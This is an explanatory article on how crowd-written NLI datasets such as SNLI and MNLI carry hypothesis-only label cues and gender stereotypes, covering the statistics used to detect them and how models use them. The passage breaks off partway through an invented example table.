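# Gender stereotypes and the hypothesis-only shortcut in natural language inference datasets

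## What is natural language inference, and where does gender enter it?

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or a program is given one sentence, the premise, and judges whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true, may be true or must be false. Researchers also call the task recognising textual entailment, and have used it for two decades to test how well computer systems understand language. Engineers now use NLI models for practical jobs such as checking a claim against a source document.

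The best-known training data for the task contains hundreds of thousands of hypotheses written on request by crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks. Because of these workers' writing habits, certain words in a hypothesis indicate the right answer even without the premise, and words for men, women and occupations carry stereotyped associations. Researchers have often called both patterns "bias", and it is reasonable to ask whether one causes the other.

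The three possible answers are called entailment, neutral and contradiction. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their workers an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Label | Given the premise, the hypothesis is | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | true | There are animals outdoors. |
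| Neutral | possibly true | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | false | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

These labels depend on more than formal logic. Inferring "animals" from "dogs" requires knowing what the words mean, and inferring "outdoors" from "field" requires knowing what fields are like. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) contrasts this kind of entailment with formal entailment, in which "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" whatever the two adjectives mean. NLI mostly involves informal entailment, so it has to draw on background knowledge, and beliefs about men and women can enter along with that knowledge.

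### How crowd workers wrote SNLI and MNLI

Before 2015 the hand-labelled collections were small. One of the larger ones, a 2014 dataset called SICK, had only 4,500 training pairs. To get enough data to train neural networks, Bowman and colleagues had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk write the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photos, but never the photo. Using the caption and general knowledge, the worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. About 2,500 workers took part, producing the 570,152 pairs of the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI.

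SNLI is an example of elicited data because workers were given a label and then wrote a sentence to fit it. A worker who must write something that "might be true" of a woman in an unseen picture has to invent a detail. Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, suspected that inventing details with so little context would encourage stereotypes.

Bowman and colleagues had other workers check about a tenth of the pairs. Four people labelled each of these pairs, and a label became official if it won at least three of the five votes, counting the original writer's. About 98% of the checked pairs reached that majority, and 58% were unanimous. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was lowest for neutral at 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

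Photo captions describe visible scenes in short sentences and seldom touch on belief, time or possibility. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore repeated the exercise with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone conversations. Their dataset, MultiNLI or MNLI, has about 433,000 pairs. Five of the genres appear only in the development and test sets, so that researchers can test models on unfamiliar material. The premises are longer than SNLI's (22 words on average against 14), and the instructions, which varied by genre, referred to a "situation or event" instead of a photo. The method was otherwise the same, with three sentences written for each premise, one per label.

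### Both sentences describe the same scene

Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but if they describe different ones, both can be true and the label is neutral. A dataset needs a rule for such cases, and either choice causes problems. If sentences are assumed to describe different events, almost the only contradictions left involve sweeping universal statements. If they are assumed to describe the same event, "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradicts a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court.

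SNLI's designers chose the same-event reading and relied on the photo to make it feel natural. A worker who reads "A dog is lying in the grass" can assume the picture shows one main dog and write a false caption about that dog.

The same convention applies to gender words. "A man is playing a guitar" and "A woman is playing a guitar" can both be true if they describe different people, but as captions for one photo with one guitarist they conflict, so the label is contradiction. Swapping the gender word is therefore a quick way to write a false caption. Rudinger and colleagues' word counts are consistent with writers doing this. In SNLI's contradiction pairs, "boys" is among the hypothesis words most strongly associated with "girls" in the premise, and vice versa.

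Williams and colleagues expected the convention to break down on abstract prose, which gives workers no scene to picture. After some trial and error with the instructions, their workers agreed about as often as SNLI's had. But workers can agree because they share an assumption, and that assumption may not hold elsewhere. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) cite an SNLI pair in which one sentence describes a race car starting up in front of a crowd and the other describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose contradiction, which is right only if the car and the man are on the same road.

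To test what models learn from such pairs, they then matched factual claims with Wikipedia sentences, most of them about something else, and labelled 1,143 of the pairs by hand; 905 were neutral. A language model fine-tuned (trained further) on SNLI alone recognised only 22% of the neutral pairs, and one fine-tuned on MNLI alone recognised 42%. These rates overstate the problem for ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs that another NLI model had already labelled entailment or contradiction. The cause they propose still looks right, because when they took a mixture of five datasets and dropped the entailment and contradiction pairs whose two sentences shared few words, the share of neutral pairs recognised rose from 54% to 69%.

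### Is neutral the right answer for an accountant?

*On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses the premise "The accountant ate a bagel" with the hypotheses "The man ate a bagel" and "The woman ate a bagel". Under the same-scene convention, the accountant and the man are the same person, so the first hypothesis is true if the accountant is a man and false if she is a woman. The premise doesn't give the accountant's gender, so the label is neutral. Without the convention, the label is still neutral, because the two sentences may be about different people.

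Small changes to the pair can change the label. Under the convention, the premise "The woman ate a bagel" contradicts the hypothesis "The man ate a bagel". The premise "The accountant ate a bagel" entails the hypothesis "A person ate a bagel". Dev and colleagues removed words such as "nun" and "salesman" from their list of occupations because those words specify gender by definition. For the remaining occupations, any answer other than neutral that follows the stereotype is a stereotyped inference.

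A serious objection to this is that the founding definition of the task does not require certainty. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) defines a text as entailing a hypothesis H if a typical human reader "would infer that H is most likely true". In its data, for example, a text calling Yemen an Arab republic entails that Yemen's national language is Arabic, although an Arab country could have some other official language. SNLI's workers were also allowed to use what they knew about the world. If nearly all the nurses in a country are women, a reader of "The nurse ate a bagel" may well picture a woman, and it is not obvious why this common knowledge should be excluded when the knowledge about Yemen is allowed.

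*Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) still uses the loose wording. It instructs a language model to answer entailment when the hypothesis is "most likely true" and contradiction when it is "most likely false". Read literally, that would justify following the stereotype by labeling "the nurse is a woman" an entailment and "the nurse is a man" a contradiction.

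The original guidelines were stricter than the definition suggests. Dagan and colleagues required the text to support every part of the hypothesis, accepted inferences that were "very probable", and told annotators to avoid examples that did not clearly meet that standard. They discarded about a third of the pairs they first collected because judges disagreed or an organiser thought the case controversial. This process was meant to exclude uncertain inferences, such as a guess about a stranger's gender.

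Even a highly probable hypothesis may not be entailed. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a text that reads "John entered a million-ticket raffle". John almost certainly lost, but the text does not entail that he lost, since somebody wins and it could be John. The paper proposes that a text entails a hypothesis when a typical reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself, not merely that it is probable. Readers can still use background knowledge, so "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France". This suggests an answer to the puzzle about nurses. Knowing that Paris is in France is enough to conclude that the Algerians are in France, but knowing that most nurses are women only makes it probable that this nurse is a woman, as the raffle odds only make it probable that John lost.

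A hypothesis can be very likely and still be labelled neutral in SNLI. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, had people rate about 61,000 SNLI pairs on a scale from impossible to certain. For the premise "A man is singing into a microphone", all five hypotheses were labelled neutral, but their ratings ran from 95% for "A man performs a song" down to 0.6% for one about the national anthem in a crowded stadium. In a pair close to the occupation case, raters gave a 92% chance that an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom is a seamstress, and the SNLI label is neutral. SNLI's workers were not consistent, though. A boy hitting a ball with a bat is labelled as entailing a baseball game, at a rated probability of only 78%, so no single cut-off on the scale would reproduce the labels.

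Later guidelines state the strict reading explicitly. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), on Hebrew NLI, tells annotators that a plausible but unstated detail is neutral and that "sounds likely" is not entailment. It describes this as the convention of SNLI and MNLI, and traces the convention to the caption-writing procedure rather than to a written rule.

Some disagreement will remain under any annotation guidelines. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found that people's differences over NLI labels often persist when researchers collect more ratings or vary the context, so carelessness does not fully explain them. One cause is the neutral label, which covers both sentences on unrelated topics and sentences where the hypothesis merely adds a detail (*Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, 2026).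 Another is that readers cannot always tell which person or event the two sentences are supposed to share (*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, 2022). A vote would not resolve the nurse case either, because even if most readers guessed that the nurse is a woman, that would only show what readers assume. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* calls defining inference by what people accept "entailment by democracy", and observes that it describes usage without giving a standard of correctness.

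For models trained on SNLI or MNLI, neutral is the right answer. The workers' instructions reserved entailment for what is definitely true and contradiction for what is definitely false, and a claim about an accountant's gender is neither. Neutral is less clearly right when someone prompts a model with the words "most likely true" and tests it on an occupation that is almost all women or almost all men, because a non-neutral answer may then reflect the prompt as much as a stereotype. For occupations with a fairly even mix, neutral is still right even with that looser wording.

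### Two senses of "bias", and how to count them

"Bias" has two meanings in this research. Chen, Jiang and colleagues write of a "hidden bias" in SNLI's hypotheses, meaning that the hypothesis alone helps to predict the answer. Dev and colleagues write of gender bias, meaning that a model treats accountants as men. Separate terms help to distinguish the two problems. A full NLI model takes the hypothesis-only shortcut when it relies on label cues in the hypothesis instead of the relation between the two sentences. Stereotyping is the social effect that Dev and colleagues describe. Either can occur without the other, since a label cue may be unrelated to any social group and a stereotype may not reveal the label.

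Two simple statistics recur in research on both. The first is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Rudinger and colleagues applied it to pairs of words, one from the premise and one from the hypothesis, to see which ideas workers added when a caption mentioned, say, a woman. Here is an invented example with 10,000 sentence pairs.

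| | Hypothesis has "she" | Hypothesis lacks "she" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has "nurse" | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Premise lacks "nurse" | 970 | 8,930 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

"Nurse" occurs in 1% of the premises and "she" in 10% of the hypotheses. If the two were independent, they would occur together in 0.1% of pairs, or 10 pairs. They occur together in 30, three times as many, so the PMI is log 3, about 1.1 with natural logarithms. A PMI of zero would mean no association, and a negative PMI would mean that the words occur together less often than if they were independent.

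The second statistic is the conditional probability of a label given a word, p(label | word), which is the share of hypotheses containing the word that have that label. Suppose a dataset has 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label, and 100 of the hypotheses contain "sleeping".

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis has "sleeping" | 5 | 15 | 80 | 100 |
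| Hypothesis lacks "sleeping" | 995 | 985 | 920 | 2,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Then p(contradiction | "sleeping") is 80/100, or 0.8, while a guess made without the word would be right a third of the time. This makes "sleeping" a give-away word in this invented dataset. PMI can also be calculated for a word and a label, as the logarithm of the ratio of p(label | word) to the label's overall share. For "sleeping" and contradiction, it is log (0.8 / 0.333) = log 2.4, or about 0.88.

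Both measures are misleading for rare words. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, has a conditional probability of 1 for that label and looks like a perfect clue. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, guarded against this by adding 100 to the raw counts before computing PMI. Adding 100 to each label's count for such a word lowers the probability to 101/301, just above a third. Rudinger and colleagues instead left out word pairs that occurred together fewer than five times, and ran significance tests on the top results.

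Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts, meaning regularities in how people wrote the data that predict the label. Gender can be part of an artefact. To write a caption that was sure to be true, workers often replaced "woman" or "man" with a word like "person", so the absence of a gender word modestly predicted entailment.

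## How can a label be guessed without the premise?

An NLI label is supposed to depend on how a premise and a hypothesis relate. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) gives the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool." It follows from "Two boys are swimming in the pool" and contradicts "Two women are swimming in the pool", so nobody should be able to tell the label from the hypothesis alone. In SNLI, though, a simple program given only the hypothesis picks the right label about two times in three.

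The test behind that figure has four steps:

1. Delete the premises from the training data, leaving the hypotheses and their labels.
2. Train a classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis.
3. Measure its accuracy on the test hypotheses, again without their premises.
4. Compare that accuracy with the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label.

SNLI's three labels are almost equally common, so always guessing the most common one gives an accuracy of only 34.3%. A hypothesis-only model that clearly beats this baseline must be using something in the hypotheses that correlates with the label.

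Three different research groups reported this test in 2018. Tsuchiya used naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers. For each label, it multiplies the label's overall frequency by the frequency of each hypothesis word among hypotheses with that label, then picks the label with the largest product. It ignores word order and scored 63.3%. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and got 67.0%. On MNLI, where always guessing the most common label scores about 35%, fastText scored 53.9% on the genres it had trained on and 52.3% on unfamiliar ones.

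In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) modified InferSent, a neural network designed to read both sentences, to read only the hypothesis. It scored 69.0% on SNLI, and beat the majority baseline there and on five of the nine other datasets they tested.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis-only | Majority baseline | Relative gain |
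|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% | 101% |
| MNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 55.5% | 35.5% | 57% |
| SPR | Templates about the people and things in a sentence | 86.6% | 65.4% | 32% |
| SciTail | School science questions and their answers | 66.6% | 60.0% | 11% |
| JOCI | Programs generated them and people rated them | 62.6% | 57.3% | 9% |
| FN+ | A program swapped one word of the premise | 61.1% | 57.5% | 6% |

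On the remaining four, the model simply gave the majority label every time.

The largest relative gains are on the two elicited datasets, which fits the idea that workers' habits are to blame. But the comparison exaggerates the support for this idea, because datasets with three balanced labels have a low baseline and more room above it. In percentage points, the gain on SPR (21) is about the same as on MNLI (20), even though nobody wrote SPR's hypotheses to fit a label. Poliak and colleagues found no clear trend by method of construction.

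They also found that the cue can come from general knowledge or grammar as well as from writing habits. SPR's hypotheses include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and general knowledge is enough to tell which is true. In FN+, the automatic word swaps often produced broken English, usually when the label was "not entailed". Among hypotheses that the model classified correctly, 88% of 50 entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that were not entailed.

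Tsuchiya's comparison of SNLI with SICK is closer to a controlled one. Both datasets describe everyday scenes and draw on the same photo captions, but SICK's sentences were derived with hand-written rules. On SICK, naive Bayes labelled almost everything neutral and scored 56.7%, exactly the majority baseline. Tsuchiya suggests that human writing may explain the difference. The amount of training data may also contribute, since SICK has less than 1% as many training pairs as SNLI.

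### What gives the label away?

Gururangan and colleagues illustrate these habits with three SNLI hypotheses written for the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For entailment, the worker described the scene more vaguely, writing that there are at least three people on a loading dock. For neutral, the worker added a purpose, saying that the woman is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family". For contradiction, the worker used a negation, saying that she is "not taking money for any of her sticks". Each of these patterns appears repeatedly under the same label.

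In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) counted SNLI's give-away words again, using 133,629 pairs, about a quarter of the training data. These are some of the words they found.

| Word in the hypothesis | Label it points to | Uses | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | entailment | 128 | 95% |
| least | entailment | 78 | 92% |
| tall | neutral | 418 | 85% |
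| first | neutral | 298 | 87% |
| winning | neutral | 186 | 88% |
| sleeping | contradiction | 1,747 | 84% |
| Nobody | contradiction | 592 | 93% |
| couch | contradiction | 477 | 81% |

A contradiction has to be false of the photo, and the quickest way to write one is to deny the caption. Most captions describe people doing something, so a worker can write that "nobody is" doing it or that the people are sleeping. Poliak and colleagues point out that the instructions neither guided workers toward less obvious contradictions nor rewarded them for writing any. Like "nobody" and "sleeping", "cat" is a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos are of dogs.

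A neutral hypothesis needs a detail that the caption neither confirms nor rules out, so workers added adjectives ("tall", "sad"), superlatives ("favorite") and reasons ("because"). *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) gives the example of a caption about a guy doing tricks on his dirt bike, paired with the hypothesis that a man is "practicing for BMX", though he could be doing the tricks for fun.

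The safe way to write an entailed hypothesis is to restate the premise in more general terms. A dog running in a field becomes an animal outside, an exact number becomes "some" or "at least", and a man or woman often becomes a person.

Entailed hypotheses also tend to be shorter because they say less, so length is a cue. In SNLI, 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven words or fewer, while the median neutral hypothesis has nine. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailment pairs, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. Length is a weaker cue in MNLI.

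The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. SNLI's workers saw an example about two dogs, in which the entailment has a general noun with no number ("animals"), the neutral hypothesis gives a purpose ("to catch a stick") and the contradiction mentions a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest cues for entailment in the finished dataset, and "couch" is in the table above. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the example probably primed the workers. This is plausible, but they did not test it by repeating the task with a different example. The example can't explain all of the habits, because negation is also a strong cue in MNLI, whose workers had different premises and instructions.

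None of these words is common enough to explain the classifiers' accuracy by itself. "Sleeping" occurs in only about 1.3% of the hypotheses that Proebsting and Poliak counted. When they restricted naive Bayes to the ten most informative words, it barely beat SNLI's majority baseline. Its 64% score with the full vocabulary comes from many small cues.

### Easy and hard test pairs

Researchers have also used hypothesis-only models to divide test sets in two. Gururangan and colleagues called a pair easy if their classifier got its label right without the premise, and hard if it did not. They trained three ordinary NLI models on the full training data, including the premises, and scored each model separately on the easy and hard pairs. The Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN) did best. Tsuchiya did the same with a different split and an older kind of network, an LSTM that reads the premise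 and then the hypothesis.

| Model and test set | All pairs | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIIN on SNLI | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| DIIN on MNLI, familiar genres | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| LSTM on SNLI | 81.4% | 90.1% | 65.6% |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded from this large gap that the models rely heavily on artefacts and that the field had overestimated how well they do inference. But a model that only copied the hypothesis-only classifier would score 100% on the easy pairs and zero on the hard ones. DIIN gets nearly three quarters of the hard pairs right, so it must be using the premise a good deal. Easy pairs may also be easier for reasons other than artefacts. "Nobody is in the pool" plainly contradicts a caption about a boy in a pool, so a model that uses both sentences should also classify that pair easily.

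In another experiment, Tsuchiya replaced every word of the premise with a symbol for an unknown word. One LSTM model still scored 66% on the easy pairs, so it had learned label cues during ordinary training. It may behave differently when the premise is readable.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the second situation. They took pairs that a hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly and edited the premise so that the right label changed, leaving the hypothesis and its cues unchanged. A full model that followed the cues would keep giving the old label. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the full pairs, was able to override the cues and use the new premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this to more tasks, datasets and ways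 of using a model, and found that some full models still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. A high hypothesis-only score therefore shows that the data contains a shortcut, but finding out whether a particular model uses it requires testing that model.

Researchers still use the hard pairs as a tougher test of SNLI models, for example in *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025). Deleting the easy pairs from the training data as well can backfire, as Gururangan and colleagues explain. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain the word "no", of which 84 are contradictions, 8 are neutral and 8 are entailments (the numbers are invented). A classifier that relies on this word labels all 100 as contradictions and gets 84 right. After those 84 pairs are deleted, "no" appears only in neutral and entailment pairs. A model trained on the rest can learn that "no" rules out contradiction, a new artefact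 that is stronger than the original.

Deleting the easy pairs also removes good examples. A model should learn that a dog is an animal, even though "animal" is a give-away word. Each easy pair is correctly labelled, but give-away words appear too often with one label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore thought it better to balance such words across the labels than to remove them.

### When is a skewed word more than chance?

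With tens of thousands of different words in a dataset, some will lean towards one label by luck. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a statistical test for telling which ones do not. They start from a strict assumption: in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should say anything about the label. In a balanced dataset with three labels, a third of a word's uses should then fall under each. The test measures how far a word departs from that:

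z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of the word's uses that have a given label, p₀ is the share expected by chance (one third), and n is the number of uses. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation for a word with n uses.

In Proebsting and Poliak's count, "Nobody" appears 592 times in SNLI, 93% of them in contradictions. Chance would produce about 197 contradictions, give or take 11 or 12, but SNLI has about 551. The deviation from chance is 0.93 − 0.333 = 0.597. Dividing this by the standard error, √(0.333 × 0.667 / 592) ≈ 0.0194, gives a z of about 31.

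Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI. Testing that many words at the usual 1% significance level would flag hundreds by chance, so they divided the 1% by 28,000 (a Bonferroni correction). A word then counts as an artefact only if its z-statistic is at least roughly 5. "Nobody" is well above that threshold, and so are a very large number of less obvious words.

PMI would miss many of them because, in a balanced dataset, it depends only on the share of uses with the label. The first two rows below use Román Jaimes's counts of two-word phrases in SNLI's training data, and the third is invented.

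| Phrase | Uses | Share contradiction | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody is | 1,784 | 100% | 1.10 | 60 |
| in the | 33,127 | 42% | 0.23 | 33 |
| an invented rare phrase | 5 | 100% | 1.10 | 3 |

The rare phrase and "nobody is" get the same PMI score, while "in the" looks harmless. The z-test instead marks "in the" as a clear artefact and shows that the rare phrase could be due to chance. Román Jaimes regards phrases like "in the" as noise and proposes a measure that ranks them lower. That makes sense for studying what the writers were doing, since "nobody is" reveals more of a strategy than "in the", which reveals hardly any.

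Weak cues can still affect a trained model. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest z for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to ALBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on SNLI, leaving the rest of the input empty. For each label, the model's average probability was higher for the 50 words with the highest z than for the 50 with the lowest, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, so the effect inside a normal sentence may be different.

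A high z also doesn't measure how useful a cue is, because even a slight association with a label will pass the test if the word appears often enough. The starting assumption is debatable too, since words carry information. A film review containing "amazing" is probably favourable. Gardner and colleagues accept this. They argue that a program for sorting reviews may as well use the word, but a test of whether the program understands reviews should not allow it to.

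They also show why collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. Suppose a task has two labels, and a writer considers examples in which a word is equally common under both. When the word appears with the label that feels wrong for it, the writer discards the example with probability r and tries again. For every example kept under the favoured label, an average of 1 − r are kept under the other, so the favoured label's share is 1/(2 − r). That share is a half when r is 0 and two thirds when r is 0.5. It doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so a larger dataset has the same bias, which is only easier to detect because z grows with the square root of n.

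Hiring more writers helps only as far as their habits differ, and everyone who reads the same instructions may pick up the same habits. Filtering is also limited, because removing the skewed uses of "nobody" would remove nearly every use of the word, but gentler filters can work better than deleting every easy pair. Using their test, Gardner and colleagues found far fewer artefacts in SNLI examples that another method had picked out as ambiguous for a model than in a random sample of the same size.

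### Why do the reported figures for SNLI differ?

Researchers have rerun the hypothesis-only test on SNLI several times since 2025. Proebsting and Poliak got about 72% with BERT, a pretrained language model, and *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) reports 70.9% with T5-XXL, a much larger one. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports the lowest figure, 57.7%.

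| Hypothesis-only model | Source | SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Tsuchiya | 63.3% |
| fastText | Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% |
| InferSent | Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% |
| Naive Bayes, a quarter of the data | Proebsting and Poliak | 64% |
| BERT, a quarter of the data | Proebsting and Poliak | 72% |
| T5-XXL | *Entailed Between the Lines* | 70.9% |
| ELECTRA-small | Román Jaimes | 61.6% |
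| ELECTRA-small | Mathew | 57.7% |

SNLI has not changed, so the differences come from the classifiers and how people trained them. Both papers that used ELECTRA-small, a model with 14 million parameters, report lower scores than naive Bayes. Mathew made two passes over the training data in large batches, while Román Jaimes made three in smaller ones. By their stated settings, Román Jaimes's model received about three times as many updates, which could account for the four-point difference in their scores.

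The 57.7% figure is poorly supported. Mathew gives it several times in the text, but the results table lists 45.8% for the hypothesis-only model. In one passage, Mathew also attributes the 57.7% to Poliak and colleagues, who reported 69.0%.

A hypothesis-only score is best read as a minimum, because a better classifier may extract more from the same hypotheses. The 72% from BERT is therefore the most informative of these numbers about SNLI, and the 57.7% mostly reflects how one small model was trained.

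The choice of classifier matters even more for MNLI. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) got 54.3% with a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, almost the same as fastText in 2018. T5-XXL reached 64.2%, so MNLI has cues that counting words and word pairs does not pick up. The same holds for ANLI, whose writers had to come up with hypotheses that fooled a strong model. The simple classifier scored 42% to 43% there, and T5-XXL scored 52.6%.

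The hypothesis-only test is now routine for new datasets, but not every version of it can find artefacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected by chance, and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts. But these scores come from prompting existing language models rather than training a classifier on the dataset's own labels, so the models had no chance to learn which wording tends to go with each label.

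*A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) used classifiers trained on a different collection of scientific sentence pairs, and inferred that there are no artefacts because accuracy fell sharply without the premise. A sharp fall does not rule out artefacts. SNLI is full of them, yet accuracy on it fell from 89.4% to 61.6% in Román Jaimes's experiment. The relevant comparison is between accuracy without the premise and the majority baseline.

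### Do current language models still use the cues?

Large language models usually label NLI pairs from a prompt, without training on the dataset, so they have less chance to learn its patterns. But they may have seen the test pairs during pretraining. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis avoided this problem by building new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models wrote the hypotheses, 168 in MNLI's style and 148 under instructions to avoid the best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels.

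All eight models the researchers tested labelled at least 93% of the cue-free pairs correctly, so current models don't need the cues. The researchers then deleted every noun from both sentences, leaving words like "not" and "never" in place. The models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs, but only 37% to 57% on the cue-free ones. When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed the negation words, all seven models they tried kept more of that accuracy on the cue-free pairs (62% to 74%) than on the MNLI-style pairs (42% to 59%). This is good evidence that the models can use the cues when the rest of the sentence is damaged. However, the samples are small, and the cue-free hypotheses tend to be longer.

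The results on MNLI are less uniform. Without the premise, OLMo 3 32B, an open model, lost 18 fewer points on easy pairs than on hard ones, while GPT-4o showed no reliable difference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could not explain why GPT-4o and the other models they accessed through online services behaved differently on MNLI. Those models may have memorised parts of the dataset, or they may rely on cues that a simple hypothesis-only classifier misses, such as the number of words the two sentences share.

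## How is gender tied to the labels in SNLI?

Gender can be associated with SNLI's labels in two ways. First, a gendered word in the hypothesis can be associated with a label. If workers wrote "person" mostly in true captions and "man" mostly in false ones, a classifier could use those words to help predict the label without the premise. Second, a gendered word in the premise can be associated with a word in the hypothesis. If workers added gossip when a caption mentioned women and engineers when it mentioned men, the pairs would contain stereotypes regardless of their labels.

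### Gender-neutral words point to entailment

Writers of true captions often left out a person's gender, so the words "human" and "person" are associated with entailment. However, Gururangan and colleagues ranked them lower for this association than "outdoors" or "animal".

"Humans" is the clearest case. Proebsting and Poliak found it in 128 hypotheses, 95% of them entailments. Chance would produce about 43 entailments, and there were about 122. The z-statistic is

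z = (0.95 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 128) ≈ 15

which is well above the threshold of about 5 for SNLI. Poliak and colleagues had earlier listed the same word with a similar share, 88%, but from only eight uses. That gives a z of about 3.3, which is too low to rule out luck. Even in the larger count, "Humans" occurs in only one hypothesis in a thousand, so it is a strong cue that rarely helps.

Leaving out gender doesn't always produce an entailment. In *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2019) ranked SNLI's two-word phrases by how unevenly they were spread over the labels. "Some humans" was associated with entailment, as when a group of people crossing a street became "some humans walking". "Tall human" was associated with neutral. In one example, the caption describes a smiling woman holding a boombox, and the hypothesis describes a tall human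 standing. The writer left out the woman's gender but added that she was tall, and the added height makes the pair neutral.

### Do "man" and "woman" point to a label?

If true captions often leave gender out, hypotheses that mention it should lean towards neutral or contradiction. But nobody appears to have published how SNLI's hypotheses containing "man", "woman" or the name of an occupation divide among the three labels. Lists of give-away words don't show this, because they include only the words most strongly tied to one label. Proebsting and Poliak used an 80% threshold and printed ten words per label. The words closest to occupations on their SNLI list are "owner" and "professional", both 83% neutral.

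*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) provides the best available substitute, a list of the 50 words with the highest z for each label in SNLI's training data. These are the words for people on those lists.

| Label | Words for people among the top 50 |
|---|---|
| Entailment | person, people, human, humans, someone, kid |
| Neutral | wife, husband, married, mother, father, parents, son, brothers, sisters, siblings, family, friend, friends, owner |
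| Contradiction | man, woman, nobody |

The pattern fits the writers' task. Gender-neutral words are safe in a true caption. Family ties are a natural guess about people in a photo, so they suit a caption that might be true. "Man" and "woman" are on the list for false captions. None of the lists includes a job title. Pronouns such as "he" and "she" probably could not appear, since the researchers left out stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is").

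These lists are still not evidence about hypotheses alone, because Serrano and colleagues counted a word as present if it appeared anywhere in the pair. Each caption has roughly one hypothesis per label, as Tan and colleagues point out, so a word in the caption adds about equally to the counts for all three labels. Any imbalance must come from hypotheses that use the word when the caption does not. Here is an invented example with 1,000 captions, 300 of which contain "man".

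| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose caption has "man" | 300 | 300 | 300 |
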